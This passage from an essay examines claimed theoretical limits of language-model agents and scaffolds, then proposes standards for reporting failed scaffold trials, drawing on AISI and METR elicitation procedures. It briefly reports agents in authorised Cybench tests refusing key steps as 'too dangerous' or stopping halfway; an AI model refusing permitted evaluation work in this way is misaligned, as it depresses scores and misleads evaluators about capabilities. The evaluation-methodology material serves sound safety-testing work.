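operations, even when the software reuses earlier calculations. A model that writes N² tokens therefore spends about N⁴ × d operations, more than the n³ that is supposed to be out of reach. An agent can also make further calls, and its tools do computation of their own. The time-hierarchy theorem applies only to systems with a cap on their total computation, and Sikka and Sikka's argument caps only a single pass.

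The paper's own example uses two tokens and strings of length 20. That gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings, so the full list is about 21 million tokens long. Llama-3.2-3B performs roughly 6.4 billion operations per token, so writing the list would take it over 10^17 operations, billions of times more than an ordinary program needs. The list would not fit in the model's context, but the model can work out each string from the one before, so a scaffold could save the finished strings to a file and show the model only the last one. An agent with a code interpreter could generate the list with a few lines of Python.

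For strings of length 300, the list would have about 10^90 entries. No computer could print that many, so the impossibility isn't specific to language models.

Two of the other examples are also easier than Sikka and Sikka suggest. The number of such strings is n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute. To check a 20-city tour, a standard exact method from 1962 can find the shortest route in about 400 million steps, instead of comparing 10^17 routes, by reusing the best routes through smaller sets of cities. The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees that some hard problems exist, but it does not show that a particular problem is hard just because the obvious method is slow.

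Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* makes the same main objection, that the theorem concerns the model's forward pass, while working agents use scratchpads, call solvers, and write and run code. The essay accepts the theorem for the forward pass. However, the theorem as written also includes agents, and the proof fails for them.

Some limits on a single pass still hold, and other researchers have proved sharper ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists several. One is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in the class AC⁰, the problems solvable by circuits of simple logic gates with fixed depth and moderate size. This class excludes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd number of 1s. A model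 that must answer immediately therefore cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long strings, but a model that may write one token per digit can do so by keeping a running answer and flipping it at each 1.

### Reasoning models and teams

Sikka and Sikka believe the limit also applies to reasoning models, though they call this an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. One of their reasons is that each step of such a model is still an ordinary pass, but many small steps can add up to a large computation. Yang and colleagues use an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal that suggests the opposite. It shows that with suitable weights (the numbers learned in training), a model with room for S tokens can solve every problem that takes about S steps. Room for about n³ tokens is then enough for a task that takes n³ steps.

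Their other reason is that the token budget for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. This can be true, and it could support a proper theorem. For example, a model with no tools and a budget of 2 million tokens cannot print a list of 21 million items. But a larger budget would raise that limit. Sikka and Sikka also cite the collapse on Towers of Hanoi in Apple's trial, but MAKER later solved the puzzle at a much larger size.

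They concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". In the Wired interview that Landymore quotes, Vishal Sikka went further and said that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". A scaffold is such a component, so these statements contradict most of the claim about agents.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a more precise account of what teams can gain. They proved that a single agent can imitate any team of transformers with the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor, as long as its context can hold the work. A team can still finish sooner. On parity, w agents can each process a share of the string and then combine their answers in pairs, which takes about

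N/w + log w

rounds. For 1,000 digits, ten agents would need roughly 100 rounds for their shares and 4 more to combine them, while the total work would stay near 1,000 steps.

Other tasks gain no speed. If different agents hold the facts needed to answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", one agent must say who the friend is before another can look up the boss. A chain of k links may take about k rounds of messages, however many agents the team has.

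Voting can be even less effective. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that if each agent sees the whole string, writes only about log N tokens, and casts one vote on the parity, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with a power of N. But N agents that combine partial answers can solve the task perfectly within the same time limit. A failed trial of voting on such a task would therefore be weak evidence against scaffolds in which agents pass on intermediate results.

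### How recursion stretches a limited context

Long computations outgrow any single context, so memory matters at least as much as the number of steps. Yang, Srebro and Li studied this limit using the call and return operations of recursive decomposition. They distinguish the active context, which the model attends to at a given moment, from the total stack, which also includes the paused parent contexts. If 50 contexts of 2,000 tokens each are nested, the stack holds 100,000 tokens, but the model never attends to more than 2,000 at once, and ordinary storage can hold the rest.

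Their main theorem is that, with an active context of size proportional to S, a recursive model can solve every problem that a computer can solve in

2^O(S)

steps, where O(S) means at most some constant times S. The active context must be large enough to hold the input.

To see why this works, suppose the model simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols in a row of cells. The model must find the symbol in cell i after step t. This depends only on cells i − 1, i and i + 1 after step t − 1, so the model can call three children, one for each cell. Each child calls three more, until the calls reach step 0, where the cells hold the input. Every call needs the input, the numbers i and t, and three short answers. Numbers as large as 2^S take only about S binary digits to write, so a small context is enough to track the cell and step even in a very long computation.

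The simulation can also require an enormous number of calls, with up to one level of nesting per simulated step. If the scaffold doesn't save answers for reuse, the number of calls can triple with each level, so simulating 1,000 steps could take about 10^477 calls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the depth can be exponential in the size of the working memory and that repeated calls can increase the running time. Saving answers would avoid much of this repetition, but their basic model does not include it.

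The table shows how much an active context of about S tokens allows when running time is unlimited.

| Type of system | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One growing context | All that take about S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Summarisation, or recursion to a fixed depth | All that need about S units of memory |
| Recursion to any depth | All that take up to 2^O(S) steps |

The time-hierarchy theorem proves that deep recursion can solve problems that one growing context of the same size cannot. The advantage of deep recursion over summarisation depends on the conjecture that some problems solvable in exponential time need more than a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

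### Can a cleverer scaffold do more?

Yang and colleagues also proved limits for every scaffold in a broad class. A scaffold in this class may contain planners, critics, several models and tools, and it may start new runs of itself. The theorems assume that each run can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and that the models and tools don't need vastly more time or memory than the scaffold.

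Under these conditions, no way of managing a single context beats summarisation, and no recursive system beats basic call and return. Recursion to a fixed depth is also no better than summarisation. This last result covers the common design in which a lead agent's helpers cannot call their own helpers.

The comparison ignores constant factors and covers only which problems a system could solve with the best possible weights. These theorems therefore don't rule out a planner that doubles a real model's success rate, or a lead agent whose helpers keep its context from becoming confusing.

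The class also leaves out writable memory, which many agents have. Yang and colleagues define a tool as a function, so the same request always gets the same reply. A folder of notes isn't a function in this sense, because what an agent reads from it depends on what the agent wrote earlier. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, review work by Schuurmans on a fixed language model that can read and write external memory. Such a system is Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The limit on single-context methods therefore doesn't apply to a coding agent that keeps notes in files, even if it runs in one simple loop.

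Cui and colleagues add that a scaffold that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever model it contains, since the scaffold could do all the computation itself. A theorem about what a model can do in a scaffold therefore has to exclude cases where the scaffold does all the computation, just as a class claim does.

### Finite-state machines with an astronomical number of states

The theorems of Yang and colleagues assume a context that grows with the problem, but any product on sale has a context of fixed size. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a fixed context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input.

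One well-known weakness of finite-state machines is that they cannot check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are identical, because they would have to store the first half. Cui and colleagues show that the usual kind of summarisation does not remove this weakness from an LLM agent whose context stays the same size. The summary has to fit in the context, so the agent's memory is still fixed, however long it runs.

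But the number of states is enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 200,000 tokens, there are

100,000^200,000 = 10^1,000,000

possible contexts. An agent that took a billion steps a second for a billion years would pass through fewer than 10^26 of them. An ordinary laptop is also a finite-state machine, since its memory is finite, and nobody concludes from this that it can't compare two long texts.

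The limit is more useful when applied to memory. A context of that size can hold at most about 415 kilobytes of information. If an agent can read a megabyte of random data only once and keeps no notes, no prompt or training will let it reproduce the data exactly. Most scaffolds avoid this by letting the agent reread its files.

Viriyasuthee also analyses common agent loops in which the model has a fixed context, breaks a goal into a limited number of subgoals, finishes each before returning to the parent goal, and never rewrites earlier results. Such a system is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack that it can read only from the top. The stack lets it check that brackets match, however deeply they are nested. But it cannot check that a text of any length consists of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, because it uses up its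 count of the a's when it compares them with the b's. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct in this class, along with designs that search a tree of possible solutions.

This result does not contradict the great power that Yang and colleagues found in a stack, because their contexts grow with the input and let each call read all of it. Like their theorems, the bound does not cover writable memory such as files. Viriyasuthee shows that the system becomes Turing-complete if it can retrieve its own earlier results and the retrieval system keeps track of where the agent is in the task.

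The running-time analysis is probably more relevant to people who build agents. Suppose a task has N parts and each depends on all the earlier ones. An agent that cannot look up past results must recompute them whenever it needs them, which takes at least 2^(N − 1) operations. For 30 parts, that is over 500 million. With retrieval, the work grows only about as fast as N² log N, which is a few thousand for 30 parts, ignoring constant factors. Both agents could finish in theory, but in a trial with a realistic budget, only the agent with retrieval would.

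### Problems that no computer can solve

Some limits apply to every scaffold, because they apply to every program. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that any language model must get infinitely many questions wrong about whether a given program halts. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a program could look up the correct answers to those questions in a table and use the model for everything else. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for a model in any scaffold, since the two together are still a program.

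Undecidability also cannot settle whether an agent can do a particular set of tasks. A table of correct answers is enough for any finite list, so no set of 12 tasks is undecidable. Programmers routinely work out whether real loops will terminate, although Mohsin and colleagues give "Will this loop terminate?" as an everyday example of the problem. The theorem guarantees that any given system will fail on some cases, but it does not show that those cases are common or important.

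The theorem also assumes that the model must answer yes or no to every question. A system that may say "I don't know" can avoid false answers, although it will leave infinitely many questions open.

Mohsin and colleagues also use diagonalisation to prove that, in any list of models that a computer can generate, every model answers at least one question wrongly. They define a function that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on. They treat this function as the truth, although they constructed it specifically to contradict the models. Web Directions comments that, under a similar proof's definition of hallucination, a pocket calculator hallucinates too.

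For tasks with a reliable checker, the theory is surprisingly favourable to agents. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that a system can always try every possible answer until the checker accepts one. If a correct answer exists, this search will eventually find it. A better method, which goes back to Levin and Solomonoff, tries out possible solving programs and shares time among them. If A is the best program for the task, the time needed is at most

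2^(length of A in bits) × (time A takes).

However, the multiplier is about 10^301 even if A is only 1,000 bits long, about as much as 125 characters of text. In Achille and Soatto's account, training is valuable because it shortens this search, since every useful bit that the training data share with the solution can halve the time. A claim that no scaffold can solve a checkable task is therefore false unless the claim specifies a budget or the task has no solution.

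### What suitable weights could do and what trained models do

Theorems about what agents can do mostly show that suitable weights exist. Cui and colleagues warn that Turing-completeness concerns only whether a system can compute a function, not whether a model can learn the solution or use it reliably. Theoretical limits call for the same caution, because a trained model may fail at tasks far below the limit, and the limit may be too high to ever matter.

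Experiments by Yang and colleagues give an idea of how large the gap can be. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logic puzzles recursively, deciding whether a set of conditions could all be true. The model learned to try a value for one variable, call itself on the simpler puzzle, and try the opposite value if that failed. This procedure solves every such puzzle if it is carried out correctly. On 100 puzzles at each difficulty level, the model got 98 percent of the easy ones right, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones. Guessing would get 50 percent at any level. The hard puzzles had more conditions than any the model had trained on.

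They also trained a very small model from scratch to analyse positions in Go on a 4-by-4 board. On positions like those in its training data, it reproduced the complete search 91.8 percent of the time. When they trained it on short searches and tested it on longer ones, it succeeded 38.5 percent of the time. Two methods that kept all the work in a single context succeeded on 1.0 and 5.6 percent of the longer searches. Recursion helped a great deal, as the theory would suggest, but the model still failed on most of the longer searches, even though with the right weights it would perform the procedure perfectly.

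A paper from September 2026 comes closer to a theorem about trained models. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, first prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its reasoning. They then allow unlimited precision and ask how much one changed token can affect the output. For an input of n tokens and a model with L layers, the effect is at most a constant times

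(ln n)^(L − 1) ÷ n.

One impossibility proof is based on how much changing a single digit of the input affects a transformer's output. This effect eventually shrinks towards zero as the input grows, but changing one digit in a sum must still change the answer. The proof concludes that if training involves some randomness and the model must follow a fixed step-by-step method, the probability that training produces a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length is zero.

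The theorem rules out arithmetic that stays perfect at all input lengths, but the limit takes effect only at lengths far beyond those people use. For a model with 32 layers, the expression above does not fall below 1 until the input is about 10^68 tokens long. At 200,000 tokens, it is still about 10^28.

In the same paper, Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers have fixed precision. The agent has a decision module, an execution module, a memory and a few simple tools. In each round, it carries out one step of a Turing machine and writes the result to memory. They again build the weights by hand, with different transformers for each machine, so the proof does not show that training would find such weights.

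They also tested ordinary trained models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. A single model had to answer in one reply. In the agent, the model chose each operation and calculated its result, while the tools only fetched the numbers and wrote the result back. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because each step was another chance to make a mistake.

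Agents of this design can in principle carry out any computation, but with GLM-4.5-Air the agent answered only 83 percent of all the expressions correctly, compared with 73 percent for the single model. Of the agent's 216 errors, 66 were wrong calculations, 60 were operations done in the wrong order, and 90 were replies that were cut off or in the wrong format.

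## What should a report of a failed scaffold trial contain?

A useful report of a failed trial lets an outside reader work out what failed and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. Few reports give as much detail as the one by Qiao and colleagues, who sorted their agent's errors by cause. Readers can see how many errors were cut-off or badly formatted replies, which a better scaffold might prevent.

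### What published evaluations leave out

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures how much information papers usually leave out. It audits 18,574 papers, published between 2022 and April 2026, that test language models in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields. A language model extracted the details, mostly from titles and abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked its work by coding a sample by hand. They also had machine-readable full text for 4,766 of the papers.

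The audit checked whether papers disclosed settings such as the prompting strategy, reasoning mode and scaffold. Among full texts where the applicable settings could be determined, only 1.18 percent disclosed all of them. When a model was capable of using tools, 5.6 percent of papers disclosed whether it had access to any. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

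Many papers did not identify the model they tested. The audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 papers named it. Most of the others said only "ChatGPT", so the audit had to assume a version.

The models were often out of date as well. Gringras and Salahshoor scored them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best publicly available model at the time of the test, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the test date. For the rest, they generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

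The audit found that papers with negative conclusions used models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones did. It reran none of the tests, so it can't show how many conclusions a newer model or a better scaffold would overturn.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, the capability level the paper claims to describe (such as the frontier), and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these three would take about two sentences, but a scaffold trial needs more, since the scaffold itself is one of the other ten items. None of the 13 headings mentions a token cap for the whole run or the scaffolds that testers tried and dropped.

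### The AISI and METR procedures

Two procedures for elicitation fill many of these gaps. AISI's protocol, from July 2025, treats elicitation as an experiment. Testers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They keep test data out of development, and they share negative results with colleagues in the same format as positive ones so that nobody repeats a failed idea.

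*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for AISI's rule about data. Testers use two to five items for open-ended exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test, which they don't look at while tuning. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. Tests of agents are formally outside the document's scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

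These percentages would not suit the team with the recursive loop. Only about three of its 12 tasks would be left for the final test, and failing all three would show only that the success rate on the wider pool is below 63 percent. The team should find other tasks to tune on and keep all 12 for the test. The guidance also says the absolute size of each set usually matters more than the percentages.

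METR's guidelines aim for a single score that reflects what people could get out of a model with a moderate amount of extra work. They have five main steps:

1. Train the model in the basics of acting as an agent, and give it the best scaffold and tools available.
2. Run it on practice tasks and sort the failures into spurious ones, such as an easily repaired bug that cuts off the instructions; real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept; and trade-offs, which have a fix that may cause harm elsewhere. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but it might then make more mistakes on other tasks.
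3. Fix the spurious failures and try to fix the others. Stop after dealing with every major cause, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the test tasks. Repair any spurious failures that remain, or count those runs as successes, but leave the real failures alone.
5. Write down why each unsuccessful run failed, and declare that the testers know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

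METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model first, to see whether the score is reasonable. It describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

AISI and METR both want to avoid underestimating a model. AISI's procedure covers how to design and record elicitation experiments so that other researchers can reproduce and compare them, while METR's covers what to do about each kind of failure and gives the model the benefit of the doubt when a failure is easy to fix. METR also starts with fine-tuning, whereas AISI's example techniques, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, leave the model unchanged.

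METR's option of counting spurious failures as successes is cautious in a safety test but awkward when no run succeeded. Suppose a search tool was broken throughout six of the team's 60 runs. Leaving those runs out gives 54 failures and an upper bound of 5.4 percent on the success rate, while counting them as successes raises the bound to about 19 percent. The best solution is to repair the tool, repeat the six runs, and report both the original count and the repair.

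### A working standard

The two procedures, together with the trials described earlier, suggest 12 items for a report of a failed scaffold trial.

1. **The exact claim and its grade.** A trial report, a bounded claim, a class claim and a theorem need different support, and readers may assume the strongest if the authors don't choose.
2. **The model's version, provider and settings, with dates.** Providers sometimes serve the same model with a shorter context or lower numerical precision. The International Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch this.
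3. **Every scaffold tried, including those dropped.** Otherwise readers can't tell whether the published design was the only attempt or one of 32.
4. **The tuning effort for each scaffold**, in hours, versions and tokens. A design that received one afternoon's work may have failed for that reason alone.
5. **A strong simple baseline with the same budget.** If a single loop also fails every time, the team has no reason to blame recursion in particular.
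6. **Separate development and test tasks.** Tuning on the test tasks usually inflates scores, which is less of a worry when the score is still zero. But a scaffold that fits its practice tasks too closely may do worse on new ones, so METR suggests also testing a version with less tuning.
7. **A positive control.** The same set-up should succeed with an easier task or a stronger model. If it never succeeds at anything, the grader or the scaffold may be broken.
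8. **A capability curve**, or at least one larger budget, because the token cap alone can cause failures.
9. **The cause of each failure, taken from the transcripts.** A broken tool is a fault in the test, while a wrong decision may be a limit of the model.
10. **Stopping rules set beforehand**, for the tuning as well as the runs. A team that expects failure can otherwise get it by giving up on a scaffold early.
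11. **The code and full logs.** With these, other people can find a scoring error or rerun the trial with one change. Canada's industry department, ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues that evaluators need to share enough about their methods for others to interpret the results accurately. If the logs contain dangerous material or test answers, an outside reviewer can read them in private.
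12. **The events that should trigger a retest.** AISI's list includes significant model updates, new tools, longer contexts, access to fine-tuning, and new agent frameworks or elicitation methods from outside groups. The two settings with which OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score would have been a good reason to retest.

### Broken tools, refusals and wrong decisions

Finding the causes of failure requires more than reading the final error message. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with ten runs per challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the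 search missed many refusals that were worded differently, so they could not use it to measure how much refusals had lowered the scores.

Such problems also occur outside that benchmark. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests, reports refusals and faulty tool use.

Dubois and colleagues recommend looking for faults in the environment first, because a missing tool can make any model look weak. They also suggest reading runs that hit a limit or contain tool errors, and runs in which an agent failed an easy task after solving harder ones. The 60 runs are probably too long to read in full, so the team could read the beginning and end of each, then look for the point where the agent went wrong.

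Refusals need their own category, because whether they count against the model depends on the claim being made. METR treats them as spurious failures, since a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. That makes sense if the concern is that someone might steal the model and retrain it. For a company deciding whether to buy the model as it stands, a refusal is a real failure.

METR counts an agent's bad habit as spurious if the agent repeatedly errs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct the habit. Applying this test still takes judgement, and the people who built the scaffold may be inclined to blame the model, so somebody else should label at least a sample of the failures.

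### The same result, written twice

The team could easily have described its result like this:

> Recursive agents cannot do these tasks. We tested a recursive agent 60 times and it never succeeded.

The second sentence is true, but it doesn't support the first, which covers models, scaffolds and budgets that nobody tested. A bounded claim would be longer (the model's name and the details of the tuning and the pool are made up):

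> We ran Model X (version of 1 September 2026, high reasoning effort) in one recursive loop, which we had tuned for two weeks on other tasks. We drew 12 test tasks at random from a pool of 300 and made five runs on each, a number we fixed in advance. All 60 runs reached the limit of 2 million tokens, including child calls, without completing the task. If repeated runs on a task are independent, this set-up's average success rate on the 12 tasks is below 4.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Its average success rate on the whole pool is below about 22 percent, also with 95 percent confidence. We did not test larger budgets or other recursive designs.

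If the team wants to write something stronger, it needs more evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the sentence.

| Stronger sentence | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| "This loop succeeds in fewer than 5 percent of runs on tasks from the pool." | Draw 47 more tasks at random, for a total of 59, and run the loop once on each new task. Every run must fail. |
| "On these 12 tasks, it also succeeds in fewer than 5 percent of runs at 20 million tokens." | Make 59 independent runs at that budget, spread as evenly as possible over the tasks. Every run must fail. |
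| "For this model, recursion is no better than a single loop." | Compare the two with equal tokens on similar but easier tasks, which at least one of them sometimes solves. Show that any advantage of recursion is smaller than a margin set beforehand. |
| "The main problem is the model and not our loop." | Show that a stronger model succeeds in the same loop, and that Model X still fails in several well-tuned scaffolds of different designs. |
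| "No recursive scaffold that a skilled team could build in three months would work." | Give several skilled teams three months each, after checking that they can rediscover an unusual scaffold known to work on another task. |
| "Recursive agents cannot do these tasks." | No experiment is enough. The team would need a proof that covers these tasks and a precisely defined class of recursive agents with limited resources. |

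Testing the third sentence requires easier tasks, because we can't tell which scaffold is better if both score zero on every task. Results on easier tasks would apply to the hard ones only if the two sets called for similar skills. The fifth sentence would remain a matter of judgement after the experiment, since a few teams can't try everything that other skilled teams might think of.

### Which items are worth the cost?

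Few groups have the resources to do all of this. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidelines for automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked readers which practices mattered most. The International Network considers it an open question which items evaluators with few resources should put first.

Rough prices help with the choice. The highest cost AISI reported for its security runs was $60 per 50 million tokens. At that price, the team's 60 runs would cost about $140, and adding a single-loop baseline of the same size would double that. The 59 runs at 20 million tokens each would cost about $1,400, as would repeating the original trial with ten more scaffolds. But if each scaffold took two weeks to tune, ten would take one person 20 weeks, so wages would cost far more than tokens.

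A small research group should start with the items that mostly take writing: the exact claim, the model's version and settings, the scaffolds tested and the effort spent tuning them, and the stopping rules. It should then add a positive control and read the failures carefully, because one broken tool or grader can make the whole trial worthless. The simple baseline also takes few enough resources to include. The group can leave out larger budgets and additional scaffolds if it makes no claims that depend on them.

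The priorities are different when the report informs a decision to release a powerful model. If the testers wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, many people may gain access to that ability. The most important items are therefore those that could reveal what the testers missed: serious tuning by a strong team, positive controls about as difficult as the real tasks, and budgets as large as a determined user could afford. Complete logs matter less because they can't make up for weak elicitation.

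Outside review is also worthwhile here. Under METR's guidelines, a reviewer can check that every failed run has a written explanation and that the testers tried to fix the same kind of failure when it appeared on the practice tasks. Ideally, METR would also have another team try to beat the score.

Retest triggers matter more for a released model than for a research paper, because the product keeps changing. If a developer tests a model without web search and decides to add it a month later, the old bound won't apply to the updated product, so the developer should repeat the test with web search before releasing the update.
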